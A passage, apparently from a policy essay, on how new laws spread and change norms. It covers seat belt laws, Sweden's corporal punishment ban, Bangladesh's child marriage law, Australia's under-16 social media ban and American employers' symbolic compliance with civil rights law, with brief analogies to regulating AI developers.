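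States with primary laws may differ from the others in ways that also affect belt use, so a state that switched is better evidence. In March 2000, Michigan moved from secondary to primary enforcement, which changed the powers of the police but not the duty to wear a belt. The State News (2004) quotes a state official who said that use rose from 70% to 83.5% in one month. The second figure matches a survey of 11,687 people in the last two weeks of that March, reported by Eby, Fordyce and Vivoda in *Michigan safety belt use immediately following implementation of standard enforcement*. Nearly half of the people who had ignored the old law obeyed the new one at once. Use fell only slightly this time. *Direct observation of safety belt use in Michigan* puts it at 81.9% that autumn, and by 2004 it was above 90%.

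### Why the two countries differed

The American average took so long to climb because the country has fifty state legislatures. That doesn't explain why use in New York stalled at half the British level, since New York had one legislature and one starting date, just as Britain did. So did the Netherlands, where a law with a fine took effect in June 1975. Dutch use doubled that year to about 50%, but in 1986 it was still only 49% among drivers in towns and 67% outside them, so Britain looks like the exception among the three.

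The cars don't explain the difference between the two countries either. When the laws took effect, new cars in both had come with front belts for well over fifteen years, so nearly everyone could comply on the first day at no cost. A sudden jump in belt use was therefore possible in both countries.

The initial increases in seat belt use were about the same size. Use rose by 53 percentage points in Britain between December 1982 and March 1983, by 41 points in New York and by 62 in New Brunswick. Britain ended up higher partly because four in ten drivers there already wore belts. But the larger difference came afterwards, when use held steady in Britain and slipped in the United States.

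Visibility probably affects how quickly people start wearing seat belts. In Britain, belt use leapt in the front of the car but climbed over thirty years in the back, where belts are harder to see from outside, even though the legal duty was almost the same. Parliament extended that duty to adults in the back in July 1991, and the government's *Thirty years of seatbelt safety* (2013) describes an immediate rise in their belt use from 10% to 40%. In April 1996, the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found only 43% of adults in the back wearing belts, compared with 93% in front. Three quarters of the people it questioned knew the law, but most thought the offence minor and said that the police rarely stopped anyone for it. Use in the back then rose to 54% in 1999, 79% in 2009 and 83.8% in 2021, according to the Department for Transport's *Seatbelt wearing rates* (2024).

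That may also be because carmakers didn't have to fit rear belts until the late 1980s, and because many people thought the back seat was safe. Visibility can't explain the gap between the two countries, since a driver's belt is equally visible in both. Secondary enforcement, however, has much the same effect as hiding the belt, because an officer who sees the offence can't stop the driver for that alone.

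The evidence on penalties is stronger. Texas avoided the early slump in belt use, and Williams and Lund say it enforced its law much more strictly than other states. In Elmira, New York, use rose from 49% to 77% after a well-publicised police campaign. West Germany made front seat belts compulsory in 1976 without a fine. Adding a 40-mark fine in 1984 raised use further. Dutch campaigns that combined policing and publicity raised use by 20 to 25 percentage points in two months, and more than half of the gain remained a year later. NHTSA's contribution to Hagenzieker's volume calls publicity without policing "ineffective" in American states where use had stalled.

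Seat belt use in Britain reached 95% before police had prosecuted anyone, which doesn't fit this pattern. Broughton's explanation, that a decade of argument had prepared drivers, is plausible but hard to test, because the whole country had been through the argument before the law began. The government also spent £680,000 on publicity just before the law began, according to Blakemore's trade magazine article *Trial goes full circle*. Enforcement probably largely decided how high American use went, and Britain probably needed less of it because most drivers were already persuaded.

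### A ceiling that moved

American belt use reached 90.1% in 2016, and every yearly figure since then has been between 89.6% and 91.9%. The lack of primary laws in some states explains very little of the remaining gap to 100%. If belt use in states without primary laws rose to the rate in states with them, the national figure would go from 91.3% to 91.9%.

Seat belt use in the United States varies by region and vehicle. In 2025, 96.2% of people in the West wore belts, compared with 88.1% in the Midwest and 85.6% of people in pickup trucks. The West has passed the British level, so the national average of 91% is hardly a natural limit for Americans.

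In 1991 NHTSA described an earlier plateau, with seat belt use settling at 40% to 50% in states after their laws took effect. That level turned out to go with weak enforcement, but a forecaster at the time could easily have mistaken it for saturation. The present plateau may also move if the pressure on drivers changes, and no one could predict this from the curve alone.

People who have not adopted seat belts account for a disproportionate share of deaths. In 2024, 8.8% of Americans in front seats wore no belt, but unbelted people made up 39.7% of front-seat occupants killed in daytime. Belts cut the risk of death in a crash by about 45%, so if everyone crashed equally often and equally badly, unbelted people would make up only about 15% of the deaths. They must also have more crashes, or worse ones. Britain has the same problem on a smaller scale, and 24% of the car occupants killed there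 between 2018 and 2022 were unbelted.

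## Sweden's ban on hitting children, and laws that run ahead of the norm

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. The ban carried no penalty, and it applied inside homes, where offenders are hard to count. Even so, within a generation most Swedish parents had stopped hitting their children, and most had come to think it wrong. The norm may have changed first and led to the law, although campaigners often cite Sweden as proof that a law can change a social norm.

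### What Swedish parents believed and did

According to End Corporal Punishment's *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children’s lives* (2023), a research summary by a campaign group, 53% of Swedish parents supported corporal punishment in 1965 and 10% in 1999. A logistic curve through those two points has a rate k of 0.068 per year, so support would take about 64 years to fall from 90% to 10%. The curve puts support at 30% in 1979, the year of the ban, which would mean that most parents already did not support corporal punishment by then. Two points can't show whether the decline was that smooth.

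The figures on parents hitting their children come from surveys that asked different questions. Some counted children whose parents had ever hit them, while others counted children whose parents hit them regularly.

| Period | Parents had ever hit them | Parents hit them regularly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | over 90% | – |
| 1970s | – | about half |
| 1980s | – | about a third |
| 1994–95 | about a third | – |
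| After 2000 | under 15% | a few per cent |

The "ever" figures come from Leviner's *The Swedish Prohibition against Corporal Punishment from a Comparative Perspective*, and the others from End Corporal Punishment. A change of question can't explain such a large fall, but its timing is uncertain, partly because children themselves weren't surveyed in the series until 1994–95. In another study summarized by End Corporal Punishment, 20% of adults questioned in 1958 said their parents had often slapped them, compared with 18% in 1981 and 2% in 2011. The adults questioned in 1981 had grown up before the ban, so nearly all of that decline came later.

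Leviner puts the share of children who suffer serious abuse at a steady 3% to 4% over several decades. Surveys in 2007 and 2011 found slightly more pushing and shaking than in 2000, but a switch from interviews to postal questionnaires makes the comparison unreliable.

### Thirty years of smaller steps

Swedish lawmakers moved toward the ban in stages. In 1949 they limited parents to "suitable" disciplinary measures, in 1958 they banned corporal punishment in schools, and in 1966 they deleted the clause in family law that let parents hit their children. Accounts differ on when parents lost their defence in criminal law. In March 1979 every party in parliament voted for the ban on hitting children. In its bill, the government called the ban "the end of the legal developments" through which society had rejected corporal punishment.

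Sweden put the ban in its family code, with no penalty attached, because the purpose was to persuade parents rather than prosecute them. Hard blows remained a crime under ordinary assault law. The government sent a brochure to every household with children, gave parents advice at clinics and printed information on milk cartons. Two years later, more than 90% of the public knew about the ban.

Swedes also became more willing to report child abuse. Police reports of it rose by 190% between 1990 and 1999, and the studies Leviner reviews attribute the rise to more reporting rather than more abuse. Only about 15% of reported cases led to prosecution.

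### Did the ban cause the decline?

Durrant (1999), in *Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban*, examined trends in Swedish official statistics and concluded that the ban had met its goals. Support for hitting had fallen, the authorities were identifying more children at risk, and prosecution rates had stayed level. Durrant added that the trends could not show that the ban directly caused these changes. Critics, including Beckett, Larzelere and Roberts, doubt that the ban caused the decline in support, since a general change in values might have produced it. Acceptance of hitting had already fallen between 1965 and 1971.

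Comparing the norm before and after a ban can't settle whether the ban changed it, because legislators seldom forbid something that most of their voters do and approve of. A ban therefore tends to arrive when the norm is already changing, as the Spanish Academy's spellings did. Comparing countries helps somewhat, since values were changing across western Europe while only some countries passed bans.

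*The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (Bussmann, Erthal and Schroth, 2009) made that comparison. In late 2007 and early 2008, interviewers asked 1,000 parents in each of five countries how they punished their children and how their own parents had punished them. The countries differed in their laws and in how much publicity there had been against hitting. The study calls an upbringing violent if the parents had more than once used a severe punishment, such as a resounding slap or a beating with an object. The last two columns below cover only parents born between 1962 and 1967, who grew up before the Austrian and German bans and mostly before the Swedish one.

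| Country | Ban | Publicity | Gave a mild slap on the face | Had a violent upbringing | Gave their children one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 1979 | continuous | 14.1% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
| Austria | 1989 | no national campaign | 49.9% | 46.4% | 15.3% |
| Germany | 2000 | brief | 42.6% | 54.6% | 14.5% |
| Spain | none at the time | since 1998 | 54.6% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| France | none at the time | no national campaign | 71.5% | 75.5% | 49.2% |

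The critics are right that the five countries already differed a generation earlier, in almost the same order. Among Swedish parents born before 1962, who were at least 17 when the ban came, 34% had grown up without corporal punishment, compared with 5% to 11% in the other four countries. The Swedish share reached 47% among parents born between 1968 and 1973 and then stopped rising. It was 45% among those born from 1979 on, the first to spend their whole childhood under the ban. Bussmann and colleagues think the ban probably helped this youngest group, but its share differs from that of the group just before it by only about one percentage point. The bigger change came when these Swedes became parents, and 90% of them were raising their children without hitting.

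The size of the declines suggests that the law made a difference. From one generation to the next, violent upbringing fell by 67% in Austria and 73% in Germany, which had bans, but by only 28% in Spain and 35% in France, which did not. If changing values alone were responsible, it should have fallen by similar proportions in all four countries. Publicity without a ban, as in Spain, seems to have done little to reduce severe punishment, since Spain did no better than France.

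This evidence is weakened by the fact that parents in a country with a ban have more reason to hide that they hit their children. Also, only about a third of Austrian and German parents knew of their country's ban, compared with almost 90% in Sweden, so the law itself seems unlikely to have caused most of the decline in Austria and Germany. Five countries and one round of interviews are not enough to support Bussmann and colleagues' claim that there can no longer be any doubt that a ban reduces violence. Bans probably sped up a decline that also had other causes, and Sweden's lead probably came from starting decades earlier.

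### How a law can change a norm without punishing anyone

Parents rarely see how other families discipline their children, so a unanimous vote in parliament, followed by a message on milk cartons, suggests to them that other people no longer approve of hitting. After a ban, a slap that might once have passed for ordinary parenting also marks the parent as someone who ignores a rule meant to protect children. Legal theorists call this the expressive effect of law, and it doesn't depend on police enforcement.

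The effect is hard to isolate in real life because laws and norms change together. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, used legal thresholds to isolate it. Suppose one driver's blood alcohol is slightly below the legal limit and another's is slightly above it. The two are almost equally dangerous, so if people think others would judge the second driver much more harshly, the law is the likely reason. The researchers described situations of this general kind to 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China and measured how socially appropriate each action seemed. Experiments like this usually pay participants for matching other people's ratings, so that they report the norm instead of their own opinion.

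Perceived appropriateness jumped at the legal limits, and the result held across different samples and ways of measuring norms. It fits a model in which people care what others infer about their concern for society. The size of the jump depends on the law. *Law and Norms*, an earlier version by Lane and Nosenzo with about 800 participants, found that laws influence norms "often, but not always", and that the strength of this influence varied by situation. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the basic effect with around 4,000 people. These experiments measure what people think others approve of at one moment. They don't show how quickly a norm changes after a reform, or whether anyone then behaves differently.

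German surveys give some idea of the delay. In 1996, 83% of parents believed that the law allowed a mild slap on the face. Germany banned all corporal punishment in November 2000. Bussmann and colleagues report that the share fell by more than two-thirds between 2003 and late 2007, to 25%, so it must still have been above 75% in 2003. Belief about the law therefore changed little for more than two years after the ban, then fell steeply over the next four, well after the government's publicity had ended. This looks like the slow start and steep middle of an S-curve. By the end, far more parents thought a slap was illegal than had heard of the new law, so many must have learned the rule without knowing its source.

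### When most people are offenders

Acemoglu and Jackson, in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, explain why some laws have no such success. Their model concerns behaviour that harms others and that the authorities rarely see for themselves, such as tax evasion or unsafe products. Each person has a preferred level of the behaviour, θ, between 0 and 1. They choose a level b and are then paired at random with a partner. It costs them something to depart from their own preference and something to differ from their partner, as when one business wants to hide half of a sale from the tax office and the other only a quarter. Without a law, the best choice is

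b = aθ + (1 − a)E[θ]

where E[θ] is the average preference in the population and a is the weight people put on their own. A small a means that people mostly follow the norm.

Now parliament sets a limit, L. The authorities detect an offender with probability η. If they don't, the partner can report the offender, but only a partner who obeys the law will do so, because an investigation would expose both. Anyone caught pays a fine and has to come down to L. If a share s of the population obeys the law, an offender's chance of punishment is

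η + (1 − η)s

If η is 5% and nine people in ten obey, that chance is 90.5%. If only one in ten obeys, it falls to 14.5%, even with the same fine and the same police. Each new offender therefore makes offending safer for everyone else. With a moderate fine, the same law can lead to either full obedience or widespread offending, depending on what people expect of one another. If the fine is large enough, full obedience is the only possible outcome. A smaller increase in the fine reduces the number of offenders, but those who remain have the strongest preferences and expect to deal with each other, so they go further beyond the limit.

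Enforcement of some laws does depend on people reporting violations. Acemoglu and Jackson cite a 2014 survey of fraud cases in which 42.2% of initial detections came from tips and 2.2% from law enforcement agencies. Enforcement of laws on AI development would also depend on tips wherever only a company's employees can see whether it ran a test.

Timing matters when each generation deals with the one before it. Suppose behaviour averages 0.6 and a new law suddenly lowers the limit to 0.2 for the young, while older people may continue as before. An older person could report a young partner who stays near 0.6, but that would force the partner down to 0.2, far from the older person's own level, and make the partnership worse for both. So older people don't report, the young expect this, and everyone in the first new generation breaks the law. Some people who prefer low levels obey later, but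 society still settles into the outcome with the most lawbreaking.

If parliament instead lowers the limit a little at a time, each step requires a small change that people are willing to make. Everyone obeys each limit in turn, and society can reach 0.2 with full compliance. The proof shows that a finite number of steps is enough but doesn't give the number. It also assumes that people care a lot about matching their partners, that the police detect little and that the fine is too small to force obedience by itself. Britain's seat belt law was abrupt and worked anyway, but police officers can see a seat belt without anyone's help.

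Sweden's four steps between 1949 and 1979 resemble the gradual path only loosely, because the ban carried no fine and each step may have followed public opinion instead of leading it.

### Child marriage in Bangladesh

A law that conflicts with custom can backfire. Bangladesh has long set the minimum age of marriage for women at 18, but 59% of women aged 20 to 24 in a recent survey had married younger. In 2017 parliament raised the maximum prison term for an adult who marries a minor from one month to two years, and the maximum fine from 1,000 to 100,000 taka (about 1,250 dollars). It also let courts permit a marriage below the minimum age if it was in the minor's "best interests".

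In *Can the law affect attitudes and behavior*, Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj (2025) tested how families responded to hearing about the new law. In June 2018 they showed rural families with adolescent daughters one of three versions of a short drama about an early marriage. The control version mentioned only the old law, the second described the new punishments, and the third described both the punishments and the exception. The versions were otherwise nearly identical.

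Ten months later, girls whose families had heard only about the punishments were 7 percentage points more likely to have married than girls in the control group. The version with the exception had a much smaller effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase in marriages appeared only where the father or a family elder had watched as well as the mother. Men who saw either new version also named a suitable age for marriage 8 to 10 months lower than the control group's.

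The researchers think parents may have hurried to marry off their daughters before the authorities began to apply the new punishments, or elders may have fallen back on tradition because the law seemed too far from their own views. The timing of the marriages suggests a rush, but the result is not statistically significant. Child marriages had also risen sharply in an earlier case, in British India, during the six months between the announcement of a minimum age in 1929 and its enforcement. But a rush would not explain why men's opinions changed, so there was probably some backlash too.

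Every family in the experiment lived under the same law, so the result measures the effect of hearing about it. Sweden used milk cartons to tell people about its own ban. Publicity about a ban may help only if the people who decide can be persuaded to agree with it. In Mexico, according to research that Amirapu and colleagues cite, raising the minimum marriage age to 18 drove marriages underground and left the share of births to girls under 18 unchanged.

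### Teenagers and social media in Australia

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. A company that fails to take reasonable steps to keep children off risks a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but the children face no penalty.

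Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 835 Australian teenagers about four months later, asking 507 about their use and 328 about what would make them stop. In the first group, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, whom the ban doesn't cover. If the younger teenagers would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older ones, the ban had stopped about 27% of those who would have used them (1 − 63.8/87.1). Use normally rises with age, so this estimate may be too high. A comparison with American 14- and 15-year-olds gives 35%, though the two countries may differ in other ways.

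Most of these teenagers had no practical reason to stop. The platforms had not removed the accounts of 64% of them, and 75% thought the restrictions were easy to get around. Only 22% believed they could face consequences themselves. A quarter of those who carried on said an adult or older sibling had helped them open a new account.

The second group said how many others would have to switch first, which the threshold models from the first section leave open. On average, 14- and 15-year-olds said they would stop if 68% of their peers did, but they believed that only 30% had. Stopping also lowered their status. Sunstein, one of the researchers, reports in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law* that 45% of teenagers thought those who complied were less popular than the rest, and only 4% thought them more popular. From the stated thresholds, Bursztyn and colleagues calculated that compliance could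 sustain itself only at around 15%, and they predicted a decline. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months later.

Stated thresholds are guesses about one's own future behaviour, but here they predicted the right direction. Other surveys suggest that the ban had some effect at first. *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* (Psychiatric News) describes a study that surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among 16-year-olds. The Australian regulator's study found that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, though more than eight in ten teenagers still used social media (Deccan Chronicle, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026). The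 regulator blamed the companies' weak age checks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Study*, 2026).

Australia's social media ban thus has separate curves for formal adoption and for conduct. Meta removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That count alone would make the law look successful, but by June the prime minister was saying that the ban was too easy to avoid, as South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reports.

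### Telling a start from a ratification

The trend before a law is the best guide to whether the law started a change or followed one already under way. Poland, which banned corporal punishment in 2010, comes closest to a case where the law started the change. The share of Poles who agreed that a child sometimes needs smacking fell from 78% in 2008 to 69% in 2011 and 60% in 2013, with no comparable fall between the 1994 and 2008 surveys. But nobody ran the survey in 2009 or 2010, so the decline could have begun during the debate that led to the ban.

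New Zealand's 2007 ban followed a change in attitudes that was already under way, and probably accelerated it. Approval of physical punishment fell from more than 90% in 1981 to more than 80% in 1993, 58% in 2008 and 40% in 2013. A logistic decline is fastest near 50%, so some acceleration was expected even without the ban, but the fitted rate constant k is also roughly twice as high after 2008 as in the fifteen years before. Fear of prosecution can hardly explain this, since police attended 143 smacking incidents in the ban's first five years and prosecuted eight. Sweden's 1979 ban probably also accelerated a change already under way, although the country's surveys are too sparse to show whether the pace changed that year.

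These bans also had an advantage that the laws in Bangladesh and Australia lacked. In all five countries that Bussmann and colleagues studied, even France, more than 80% of parents said they wanted to raise their children with as little violence as possible. A ban required them to live up to an ideal they already held, and a parent can stop hitting even if other parents don't. But a teenager who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay, so unless a law gets many teenagers to quit at once, few will stay off it for long. An AI developer that delays a release for safety tests while its rivals carry on is in much the same position.

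## Organisations under new law: American cities and employers

Writers, drivers and parents decide for themselves whether to follow a new rule, but an organisation, such as an AI developer, can write a policy or open an office to deal with the law while most of its staff carry on as before. The Israeli law firms were organisations too, but they were using a new law rather than obeying one. Some of the longest records of organisations that had to obey a new law come from the United States, where sociologists have dated reforms in city halls from the 1880s and in workplaces from the 1960s.

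### Merit-based hiring in American cities

In the late nineteenth century, American city governments commonly gave jobs to supporters of the winning party. Civil service reformers, who mainly targeted corruption in the larger cities, wanted governments to hire by examination instead. Hardly any city did so at first, but by the 1930s hiring by examination was extremely common.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) compared required reform with voluntary reform over this half-century. According to AcaWiki's summary of their study, *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, they examined 74 cities in three states that required the reform and 93 randomly chosen cities in states that did not. They recorded when cities adopted it between 1880 and 1935 and tested which city characteristics predicted adoption.

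Where the state required merit-based hiring, most adoption came early and the curve soon flattened, as the Bass equation predicts when outside influence (p) is strong. Elsewhere the reform spread gradually over decades. The Spanish spelling reforms don't show whether a burdensome and unfamiliar duty would also take hold quickly. Merit-based hiring was both, since it took away jobs politicians were used to handing out, and cities under a mandate still adopted it fast. But the dates show only when a city set up the system, and a mayor could appoint an examination board and still give jobs to friends.

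Among the cities that were free to choose, the reasons for adopting changed over time. Before about 1915, cities were more likely to adopt merit-based hiring if they were large and had many immigrants and many people who could not read, which Tolbert and Zucker took as signs of a need for reform. After that, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the first cities had adopted merit-based hiring to solve a problem, and that later ones adopted it because it had become a social norm, expected of any respectable city.

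The predictors could also have faded without a norm, but a norm better explains why adoption continued until the reform was almost everywhere. Suppose that half of the troubled cities had a party machine strong enough to block reform, and the other half reformed quickly. After twenty years, the only troubled cities left would be those with machines. Size and immigration would then be poor predictors of which city would reform next, even if nobody's idea of a respectable city had changed. But adoption should also have nearly stopped once the willing cities had reformed, and it didn't.

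### Three pressures that make organisations alike

In the same year, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published *The Iron Cage Revisited*, an essay on why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from anyone else an organisation depends on, such as a large customer. Imitative pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful. Professional pressure (which they called normative) comes from people who had the same training, read the same journals and move from one employer to another.

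Coercion corresponds roughly to p, or outside influence, in the Bass equation, and imitation to q, or peer influence. Professional pressure belongs partly to both. A conference speaker who recommends a new policy to a hundred companies is an outside influence, because the speaker reaches them whatever their rivals are doing. A manager who changes jobs and brings the old employer's policy along spreads it from one adopter to the next, which is peer influence.

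The reasons for adopting a practice can also change as it spreads. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, a study of American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Edelman (1990) expected coercion to matter most in the early years and imitation later, and called the personnel profession the "engine" of the process.

### Grievance procedures around San Francisco

From July 1965, the Civil Rights Act banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That September, President Johnson ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" as well. Neither measure required employers to let workers appeal against a manager's decision, and Edelman studied why many employers began to allow such appeals anyway.

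The sample was 52 organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, chosen from the telephone directory. Fifteen were government agencies and the rest were private firms, and they had between 30 and more than 100,000 employees. Researchers asked each personnel director when the organisation had first created a grievance procedure for non-union workers. Edelman counted only written policies that allowed at least two levels of appeal, which excluded vaguer open-door policies.

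| Period | Organisations creating their first procedure | Share with one at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1964 | 9 | 19% |
| 1964–75 | 7 | 31% |
| 1975–83 | 16 | 62% |

The shares come from Edelman's counts and leave out two organisations that could not date their procedures. Including them brings the final figure to 65%. In the first decade after the Act, fewer than 2% of the organisations without a procedure created one each year. Over the next eight years, the annual rate was about 7%. The share of the sample with a procedure did not reach half until about 1980, some fifteen years after the law took effect.

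This looks like the first half of an S-curve, and Edelman's statistical tests support that. A model in which the rate of adoption grows exponentially over time fits the years from 1964 to 1983 far better than one with a constant rate. Edelman read this as contagion, with each new procedure making it more awkward for other employers to have none. But the model uses the date rather than the number of earlier adopters, so anything else that grew during those years would explain the result equally well. The logistic constant k rises from about 0.06 per year in the first period to 0.16 in the second, whereas under steady contagion it should stay the same. The difference may be partly chance because there are so few organisations, but it suggests that the pressure itself increased.

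The employers closest to the government created procedures first. Private firms with substantial federal contracts did so at 3.2 times the rate of other private firms. Public bodies and contractors, taken together, led mainly in the years up to 1975, and large organisations led small ones mainly in the same period. After 1975, whether an organisation had created a new personnel office was the better predictor, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. So the early adopters were the ones the government could most easily see and punish, and the later ones seem to have learned about the practice from their own specialists.

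Unions made no measurable difference, which counts against the common theory that employers offered appeals to keep unions out. When personnel directors could say why they had created a procedure, they mostly mentioned fairness or the law, including wanting to avoid lawsuits. Edelman trusted these answers less than the dates because directors could give no reason for about half of the procedures.

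### Seven quiet years, then a rush

Dobbin and Sutton's larger study, *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), shows more clearly what changed in the 1970s. In it, 279 employers reported when they had set up various kinds of office, none of which the law required. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share with a personnel office doubled to 70%, the share with a benefits office to 35%, and the share with a health and safety office to over 30%. The share with an equal employment office rose from almost none to 40%.

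The Civil Rights Act made discrimination illegal without defining it. The ban seemed to cover only practices designed to discriminate, and most employers had little idea that it might apply to them. Congress had created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to enforce the ban, but at first the commission could only try to persuade employers. Sanctions were rare throughout the 1960s.

That changed within about a year. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* against job tests that shut out one group more than another, even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Late that year the government extended affirmative action to small contractors, and by one estimate it then covered four-fifths of American enterprises. In 1972 Congress gave the commission the power to sue. Discrimination suits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000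 by the end of the decade.

How long the law appears to have taken therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Counted from 1964, employers' response starts slowly, as if they had been waiting for one another. Much of that slow start disappears if the count begins in 1971, when a violation first became likely to have consequences for them. British drivers responded when the duty to wear seat belts began, rather than when it was voted on, whereas American employers responded only when theirs was enforced.

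Vagueness also affected what employers did once they took the law seriously. In *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues (1993) describe how employers experimented. Some set numerical hiring quotas. Others wrote tests meant to select people objectively, or drew up formal rules for hiring and promotion to limit favouritism by managers. In the early 1970s, court decisions and new legislation discouraged quotas and tests but not formal rules, which spread. By the end of the decade, employers were widely using 33 different practices against discrimination, according to a count that Dobbin and Sutton cite.

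No one in 1964 could have listed what compliant employers would be doing in 1980, because employers and judges had not yet worked it out. A forecaster would have had to predict which practice would spread as well as how fast. A precise duty avoids this problem. Dobbin and Sutton contrast the vague American ban on discrimination against disabled people with a French law that required employers to reserve 3% of their jobs for disabled people, a figure an inspector can check on the first day. French firms also developed far fewer internal rules of the American kind, since they had less to interpret.

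Personnel managers took advantage of the uncertainty by telling their superiors that a dedicated office would protect the company in court, and they exaggerated the risk of being sued to get money for it. A 1980 article recommended a "Good-Faith-Effort Strategy", whose central element was an office to show that the employer was trying. Edelman attended a two-day workshop where a speaker spent more than half an hour on the advantages of grievance procedures, including the "appearance of fairness".

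In 1975 the specialists had recommended these offices in management journals as a way to obey the law, but by the mid-1980s they were recommending them as good business. Dobbin and Sutton think this explains why employers continued to open them after President Reagan, who took office in 1981, cut back enforcement. If fear of the government had been the only cause, adoption should have slowed then. Some fear remained because workers could still sue on their own, but the continued spread is good evidence that professional and peer pressure had replaced coercion as the main cause.

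Employers had therefore at least partly internalised the offices, but that does not show they had internalised the duty to treat workers equally. A company can come to regard an equal employment office as a normal part of any large firm and still promote mostly white men.

### How employers' policies became legal proof

Like employers, judges had to decide whether a company had discriminated, and they rarely had direct evidence of what a manager had been thinking. They could, however, see a written policy. Edelman cites *Cleary v. American Airlines* (1980), a California unfair-dismissal case, as an example of a court treating a company's grievance procedure as evidence that it dealt with its workers fairly. The *Harvard Business Review* reported this to managers in 1982.

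Employers invented procedures to satisfy a vague law, and other employers read in personnel journals that the procedures would help in court. Once the procedures were common, judges began to treat them as what a law-abiding employer does, which gave the remaining employers another reason to adopt them. Edelman and several co-authors call this legal endogeneity, meaning that courts take their idea of compliance from the organisations the law is supposed to regulate.

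*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more deferential to employers' structures over the period. They deferred most when the worker had little power and when the legal question depended on something nobody could observe directly. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) looked at who won, and reports that employers did much better when judges treated the presence of such structures as a sign that there had been no discrimination, without examining how they worked.

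The two studies use the same set of cases, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The direction of causation is also unclear. A judge who had already decided for the employer might cite its grievance procedure to support the decision, so the procedure could appear in many opinions favouring employers without having affected any of the outcomes. The rise in deference over time is harder to explain this way, because judges in 1970 also needed reasons for siding with employers and used this one less often.

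In 2011 the Supreme Court heard a suit that female employees had brought against Wal-Mart. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether a company with a clear policy of equal treatment could still harm a class of women by leaving decisions to local managers. *Policies in Practice*, an article in Contexts by a sociologist of workplace inequality, says it could and adds that "Policies on the books don't guarantee anything." The court ruled that the women could not sue as a group, and the majority opinion mentioned Wal-Mart's announced policy against sex discrimination.

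### The charge of symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means setting up structures that display obedience to a law while changing little of what the law was meant to change. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that an organisation's survival can depend on having the departments and procedures that outsiders expect, and that these may have almost nothing to do with its daily work. Sociologists call this separation decoupling.

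Edelman applied the idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a national survey of 346 organisations. According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to Edelman's work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the Civil Rights Act left employers to decide what discrimination meant and how to measure their own compliance. Edelman argued that employers gain this freedom when a law is ambiguous, when it regulates procedures more than results, and when enforcement is weak. They respond with visible structures, because a new office satisfies outsiders but demands little of the managers who make the real decisions.

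The charge is plausible, but the early evidence for it was thin. In the Bay Area study, several personnel directors volunteered that workers rarely used the grievance procedures, but Edelman did not collect figures on use. Workers may have feared retaliation or expected to lose, but they would also have had few complaints if the procedures had made managers more careful. Edelman concluded that a grievance procedure "may well be a symbolic gesture" with no real benefit to workers, but that it also gave them a forum they had never had before.

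Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, object to the way sociologists describe such cases. An institution is usually defined as something that people take for granted as necessary and that shapes what they do. If everyone inside a company knows that its equal employment office is for show, the office may look legitimate from outside, but nobody there has accepted its purpose. "To be institutional, structure must generate action," they write. They also treat institutionalisation as a matter of degree, and criticise most research for treating it as all-or-nothing. Counting offices has the same fault, because it treats an office that can veto promotions the same as one whose only employee has little to do.

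### What the structures did to hiring

Better evidence came from comparing employers' policies with the makeup of their workforces. Federal rules require private employers with at least 100 workers to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) combined these reports with a survey of when 708 private workplaces had adopted various diversity measures, covering 1971 to 2002. They examined how the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management changed.

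Diversity training and rating managers on diversity had the least effect, while mentoring and networking programmes helped modestly. The broadest gains came where employers had made somebody responsible for the result, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or a dedicated member of staff. Training and mentoring also worked better in those workplaces. Edelman's charge therefore seems right about some of the most popular measures but wrong about others, including some of the offices that looked most symbolic. Employers who appoint a person with real responsibility may have been more determined to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of the appointment.

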